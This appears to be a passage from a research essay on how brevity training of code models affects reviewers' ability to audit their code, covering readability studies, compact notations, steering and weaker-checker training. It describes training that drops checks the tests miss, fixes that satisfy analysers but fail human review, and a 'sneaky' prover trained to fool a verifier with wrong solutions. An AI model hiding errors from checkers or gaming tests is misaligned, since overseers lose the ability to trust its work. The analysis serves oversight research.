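| Missing comments | 60 | 10 | More common |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 | Less common |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 | Unclear |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 | Less common if the model drops needless steps |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 | More common if the reward counts characters |

In this sample, 18% of the model-written programs were excessively complex, compared with 6% of the human-written ones. The models also used redundant variables, unnecessary blank lines, and calls to libraries whose role the code didn't explain. Much of this is padding, whereas most reading experiments start from tidy code and make it worse, so they would overstate the harm of removing padding from a wordy model's output. But the models rarely left out a comment that the reader needed, and brevity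 training could take away that advantage.

Reviewers who read the same model's code every day may also learn the constructions it uses most, whereas participants in an experiment see an unfamiliar style for a few minutes. Experiments would then overstate how hard compact idioms are to read in the long run. The evidence that models write in a uniform style is mixed. Inconsistent style was slightly less common in the model-written programs than in the human-written ones, but the readability scores of machine-written code varied more from task to task, perhaps because Ye and colleagues combined five models. Familiarity is also a risk, because auditors may start to skim.

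Fluent code could also encourage reviewers to skim. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability between solutions that passed their tests and those that failed (p = 0.27), though only about 5% failed, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. If a model's wrong answers look as tidy as its right ones, reviewers can't use tidiness to spot errors.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked developers to review three programs, each written by a different model, that were supposed to build an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Six of the ten respondents said they would choose to work on a program that passed two of seven tests, and four chose one that passed five. This illustrates that a preference for one program over another is a poor guide to which is more correct. It doesn't show that anyone thought the weaker program was correct,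 since a developer might sensibly prefer well-organised code even if it has more bugs to fix.

### How training selects short code

In an experiment on names or syntax, the researcher decides which version is short. Both versions do the same thing, or both contain the same planted defect, so length is unrelated to correctness. Training instead selects short programs from those that pass the tests, and a program can be short because it leaves out something the tests don't check.

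Suppose a model includes the guard for invoices without a status in 70% of the versions of `total_paid` it writes, and no test contains such an invoice. A developer generates eight versions that pass the tests and keeps the shortest as a training example. If the versions differ only in the guard, the shortest has it only if all eight do, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If a test does include an invoice without a status, every version without the guard fails, so the training example always has it.

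Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure more gradually. Many methods reward the model for good output but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose that every passing program earns the same reward, minus a cost c for each token, and that β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. In the ideal solution, the probability of a passing program y is proportional to

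p₀(y) · exp(−cL(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is its probability before training and L(y) is its length in tokens. The guard takes ten Python tokens, so training multiplies the odds of writing it by exp(−10c / β), as long as the rest of the program stays the same. With c/β = 0.1, the share of programs with the guard falls from 70% to 46%. With c/β = 0.3, it falls to about 10%. Ten tokens of dead code would become less likely by exactly the same factor.

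An experiment on names or syntax wouldn't reveal that training removes checks, because the researcher gives both groups a function with the check or both groups a function without it. Even a perfect measurement of how well people read short code wouldn't show how often training removes a check. Predictions based on reading experiments alone would therefore be too low whenever the tests used in training have gaps.

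The defects that remain would also be the hardest for a team to catch. An ordinary test would catch many planted errors, such as a reversed comparison. But a check that disappears in training has, by definition, no test in the training set, and if a team's own tests have similar gaps, only its reviewers could catch the omission. The count of 93 working patches that RECAP broke likewise includes only breakages that the benchmark's tests could detect.

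Selection for length doesn't always make code less safe. A model that learned to prefer `invoice["status"]` to `invoice.get("status")` would save two tokens and, as in the golfed version of `total_paid`, keep part of the guard's protection. Shorter programs may also contain fewer mistakes of other kinds because they have fewer unnecessary steps. Selection for length does create pressure against untested checks, but the strength of that pressure depends on the reward, the tests and how often the model wrote such checks before training.

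### Limits that all readers share

Defenders of the reading experiments can reply that the limits of human memory and attention don't depend on who wrote the code. If people forget what `s` stands for, they will forget it whether a person or a model chose the name. A reader who thinks Python applies `or` before `and` will misread `a and b or c` in either case.

This is a good reason to trust the direction of several findings. Single-letter names give readers less to remember the code by, missing parentheses cause errors, and people are less likely to find a bug in the last file of a long change than in the first. The same applies to the link Baum and colleagues found between working memory and delocalised defects.

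The reply gives less reason to expect the size of an effect to transfer. The 18% delay that Hofmeister and colleagues found with single letters also depended on the length of the functions, the choice of letters and the type of defect. A reviewer may also have help that participants lacked, such as a tool that renames variables or a model that explains an expression. Such help could reduce how much the reviewer has to remember, though a wrong explanation would add a new source of error.

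Findings that depend on what readers have seen before may also fail to transfer. Programmers misread rare constructions partly because they are rare, and a widely used model could make one common within a few months. If `-~n*2` appeared in half of all pull requests, most reviewers would soon learn what it meant. Repetition would help them less with `limit or 10`, which already looks correct even though it replaces a limit of 0 with 10.

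## Training for brevity and readability together

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing offsets the harm that shorter code does to reviewers. Having less to read might offset it. Developers could also prevent the harm, either by expanding the code before review or by training a model to write code that is both short and readable.

### Short for the model, ordinary for the reviewer

Developers pay for the tokens a model writes, but reviewers can read the code in a different form. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *AI Coders Are Among Us* to design SimPy, a compact grammar for Python. SimPy gives keywords and operators such as `def` and `+=` a single token each, and drops punctuation that a parser doesn't need, such as the colon after an `if` condition. Every SimPy program has the same syntax tree as an equivalent Python program, so a converter can translate between the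 two by fixed rules. Across 14 tokenizers, SimPy reduced the number of tokens in a large collection of Python files by 8.6% to 34.7%, with a reduction of 10.4% for GPT-4's tokenizer.

The models also had to learn the new grammar. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that three small models solved on the first attempt after different kinds of training.

| Model | Python only | SimPy only | Python, then SimPy |
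|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | 4.51% | 2.93% | 4.82% |
| TinyLlama | 10.00% | 5.91% | 10.12% |
| Pythia | 5.79% | 7.01% | 5.67% |

Training on SimPy alone made two of the three models worse. Training on Python first and then SimPy roughly matched the Python-only results, but it took a second round of training. For CodeGen-NL, this added 55% more training steps, which the Python-only version did not receive. The extra training could therefore be masking a small drop in performance from SimPy.

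*Token Sugar* describes a method that abbreviates whole patterns of code. The researchers searched about 15,000 solutions to exercises on the website LeetCode for common patterns that use many tokens, and gave each of 799 patterns a special token of its own. One of their examples is a program that adds up the digits of a number. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```python
number = 12345
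total = 0
while number > 0:
    total += number % 10
    number = number // 10
print(total)
```

The researchers' version takes 40 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. If circled numbers stand for the special tokens, the short form looks roughly like this:

```
number = 12345
total①
②number
    total;number③
④total
```

Their short form takes 23 tokens. To expand it, a converter looks up each special token in a table and fills in the names written beside that token. The first special token means "set this variable to 0", the second means "repeat while this is above 0", the third stands for both lines inside the loop, and the fourth means "print this". The names stay as they were, so the expanded program is identical to the original.

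The shorthand removed 15.1% of the tokens from the LeetCode solutions, or 22.4% when combined with SimPy. The researchers also trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write it, and the models' generated code used 7.7% to 11.2% fewer tokens. Two of the models each solved one fewer HumanEval problem than after the same training on ordinary Python, and the third solved the same number. All the shorthand the models wrote expanded successfully.

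However, a shorthand can expand successfully and still be wrong. If the table also had a token for "set this variable to 1" and the model wrote it by mistake, the converter would produce `total = 1` without an error. A reviewer would be as likely to find this bug as if the model had written the line in full, and the stable scores suggest that such mistakes were rare. The researchers calculated the savings by comparing each program with its own expansion, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the models had started to favour constructions that have a shorthand. No one reviewed the expanded programs for defects.

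The reviewer also needs to read the version that the computer runs. Sun and colleagues note that a special interpreter could run SimPy directly, without converting it to Python. If the reviewer still read a Python conversion, a fault in the converter could make it differ from the program that runs.

Layout is the easiest thing to remove and restore in this way. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned two commercial models on just 50 Java samples without optional layout. This cut the output of Gemini 1.5 by 35.9% and that of GPT-4o by 24.8%, with no statistically significant change in correctness. Prompting was riskier. When they only asked Gemini 1.5 to leave out the layout, it often removed spaces or line breaks that the language requires, which a formatter cannot reliably restore. Its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

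These methods let reviewers read the expanded program instead of the compact code, but the expanded program is as long as ever, so reviewers have no less to read. Another advantage is that the models learn from complete programs in a shorter notation, so the training doesn't favour programs that leave something out.

Shorthand could also help preserve checks when a developer penalises length. The guard in `total_paid`, which stops the function when an invoice has no status, takes ten Python tokens. A shorthand for "if this is `None`, raise a `ValueError` with this message" would take about four. In the earlier calculation, a penalty with c/β = 0.1 reduced the share of programs with the guard from 70% to 46%. With the shorthand, it would fall only to 61%. Under the stronger penalty of 0.3, the share would fall to 41% with the shorthand, compared with 10% without it.

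### What a tool can put back

Most brevity training doesn't provide a table for expanding the shortened code. A tool that receives only the short program can still restore some of what is missing, depending on how the code was shortened.

| What training changed | What a tool can restore | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Standard spacing and indentation | Where blank lines separated groups of statements |
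| Statements | A longer form that behaves the same way | Whether the short form did what its author intended |
| Code replaced by a helper | The helper's code, shown beside the call | Whether the helper suits this use |
| Names | A plausible guess | Whether the guess is right |
| Comments | A description of what the code does | Facts and intentions missing from the code |
| Checks | Nothing, from the code alone | Whether there should be a check |

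Unfolding statements requires more care than restoring layout. A tool that turns `x += y` into `x = x + y` changes the program if `x` is a list that other code is using. A tool can rename variables without changing what the program does, and another tool can verify this by comparing the syntax trees, but neither can verify that `s` meant "status" and not "state". A wrong guess could do more harm than keeping the letter, since plausible but false names encourage readers to make quick mistakes.

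A deleted check cannot be recovered from the code alone, because different originals can be shortened to the same program. Suppose one team wants `total_paid` to stop when an invoice has no status, and another wants it to skip that invoice. A model deletes the check from the first team's function and correctly writes the second team's function without one. The two functions are now identical, so no tool can determine from the code which one is faulty. A tool could do so if it also had the task description and the requirement was written there.

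### Rewriting code for readability

A language model can attempt all of these repairs at once, but it may change what the code does. In *Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) asked models to make Java methods more readable. Two of the researchers then manually compared 500 original methods with their rewrites.

| Model | Rewrites that changed behaviour | Average lines added per rewrite |
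|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.4% | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on developers' edits | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.2% | 16.4 |

The figures for added lines come from the 342 methods that all three models rewrote without changing their behaviour. Each model changed the behaviour of at least one method in nine, so a tool meant to help reviewers can introduce the kind of defect they are most likely to miss. The differences between models in how often this happened could be due to chance. In one case, the fine-tuned model added an instruction that deleted the first line break from the method's result. The researchers also give the example of a rewrite that drops a check that a column exists in a data file.

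Three of the researchers also rated the 342 methods without knowing who or what wrote each version. They judged that GPT-4.1 had improved readability in 67% to 87% of cases, depending on the rater, and they usually preferred its version to the project developers' version. They liked the smaller model's rewrites less after it was fine-tuned on 25,459 real edits, apparently because developers' edits tend to be small. The models they preferred added about four times as many lines as the developers did, so a team that rewrote compact code this way could add back much of the length that brevity training had removed.

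One of the three raters agreed with the other two barely more than chance would predict, and none of them looked for planted defects, so the study does not show whether the rewrites would help anyone audit the code. That would also depend on which version the team ran. If the team ran the rewritten code, a reviewer could at least see any error the rewriting introduced. If it ran the compact code and used the rewrite only as a reading aid, the reviewer would sometimes approve a program that behaved differently from the one in use.

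A plain-English explanation leaves the code unchanged but has a similar weakness. A model that sees only the short program can explain `-~n*2`, but not why a missing check is needed. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanatory comments did not make programmers more accurate on average, and programmers were more confident when the comments were incomplete. No one seems to have tested how many defects people miss in compact code with and without an automatic explanation.

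Compact text may also be difficult for an automated reviewer. In *Token Sugar*, GPT-4.1 completed 94.5% of half-written HumanEval solutions correctly in ordinary Python, but only 51.2% when the first half used the unfamiliar shorthand. Adding examples of the shorthand to the prompt raised this to 54.9%. This is an extreme case, because ordinary compact Python is familiar to these models.

Abbreviations can also increase total token use. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a log of 200 events from a simulated online shop and asked five questions about it. Abbreviating the log made it 17% shorter, but the whole session used 67% more tokens because the model took longer to work out what the abbreviations meant. It answered all five questions correctly with both formats. The test ran only one session per format and used logs rather than code, but a team that shortened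 names in its code to save tokens might lose those savings during automated review.

### Rewarding readability as well as brevity

Developers could avoid the need for repairs by training for several goals at once. The simplest way is to add the goals together in one reward:

R = p + aq − bL

Here p is the share of tests passed, q is a readability score, L is the program's length, and a and b are the weights on readability and length. Adding the terms is a problem because a gain in one can offset a loss in another. The sum also depends on the readability score, and the available scores only weakly predict what people understand.

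A recent attempt to control readability uses three measures: the density of comments, the quality of names, and cyclomatic complexity. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, steer a model towards all three without retraining it. They show the model contrasting examples, such as code with clear and obscure names, and record how its internal activity differs between them. From these differences they calculate a direction for each measure. As the model writes, they push its activity along those directions:

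h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

In this outline, h is the activity in one layer of the model, each v is a direction in which to push that activity, and each α is the strength of the push. The researchers keep the directions at right angles so that, for example, a push for more comments interferes less with naming. A developer can adjust the strengths for each user, which is useful because people disagree about what is readable.

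Steering can make the code less correct. Gao and colleagues derive an upper limit on this loss, and cite earlier work by Wolf and colleagues in which the benefits of steering grew in proportion to its strength, while the damage to a model's general ability grew with the square of the strength. If code follows that pattern, halving the strength keeps half the benefit with a quarter of the damage, so gentle steering does less damage relative to its benefit. However, the theory measures correctness by whether the model can pick the correct program in a multiple-choice question, which is easier than writing one.

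The three measures also do not penalize removing checks. Deleting the guard from `total_paid` lowers its cyclomatic complexity, leaves its names unchanged, and raises the share of non-blank lines that are comments from one in ten to one in eight, so the faulty version scores at least as well on every measure. If a reward combined these measures with brevity, both parts would favor removing the guard, and only a test with a missing status would penalize the removal.

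Few of the studies in Kadam's October 2026 review looked for such side effects. Where a technique did improve its target, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of the results, and the researchers did not report it in nearly three in ten. Some techniques meant to satisfy an automatic code analyser produced fixes that passed the analyser but failed human review.

Kadam then compared the most prominent techniques with best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative in which a model writes several programs and an automatic ranking picks one. With equal computing budgets, only one of 66 techniques clearly beat sampling on the technique's main target, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did clearly worse. Fine-tuning and repeated correction with an analyser beat sampling only on the analysers' own counts of problems. Another model, acting as a judge, rated the repeatedly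 corrected code lower.

Requiring every program to pass its tests before its readability or length counts would stop the model from sacrificing correctness, but only for behaviour those tests cover. In the studies Kadam reviewed, correcting code with an analyser mostly preserved correctness when programs had to pass tests. But in Kadam's own experiments, this technique lowered scores on one benchmark's hidden tests by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the programs had to pass the public tests. The benchmark is old and models may have seen its answers, and the loss did not appear on newer problems.

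Best-of-n sampling has the same limitation. If it ranks shorter programs higher, it will tend to pick one without the guard, as keeping the shortest of eight passing programs did in the earlier example.

### Training against a weaker checker

Another approach is to reward a model for work that somebody less capable can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

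The reward behind this result didn't depend on length, so training for correctness alone can apparently make a model's work harder to check. An experiment on brevity training therefore needs a comparison model with the same training but no reward for short code. Otherwise, researchers could blame brevity for harm that has another cause.

To make the solutions easier to check, the researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. After each round, they trained a new verifier, adding the latest sneaky solutions to its training data. A solution that the verifier rated below the average attempt at the same problem received a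 score of −1, even if it was correct, which strongly pushed the prover toward clear writing.

By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those from before training. The model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". The main experiment with people covered 15,983 judgements.

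The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. The sneaky role also carries a risk, because training a model to hide errors from a checker may teach it to hide them from people too. In a small pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky model's errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

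Kirchner and colleagues suggested that future work use one model to solve the problem in any form and a second to turn the solution into something people can check. The models that rewrite Java for readability are similar to the second model, and their errors show that the translation itself needs checking.

The researchers illustrated their concern with a sorting program that sacrifices clarity for conciseness, but their experiments did not include code. Half of the solutions in the experiments were wrong, and people had 45 seconds to judge each one. An auditor usually has longer, and far fewer than half of the changes in a normal review queue are wrong. The method also requires solutions already labelled as correct or incorrect, which the researchers could do for maths problems because they had the answers. For code, the labels would normally come from tests. If no test included an invoice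 without a status, the version of `total_paid` without its guard would be labelled correct, and the verifier would learn to accept it. To train a verifier to detect missing checks, developers would need examples labelled by someone who knew what the code was supposed to do.
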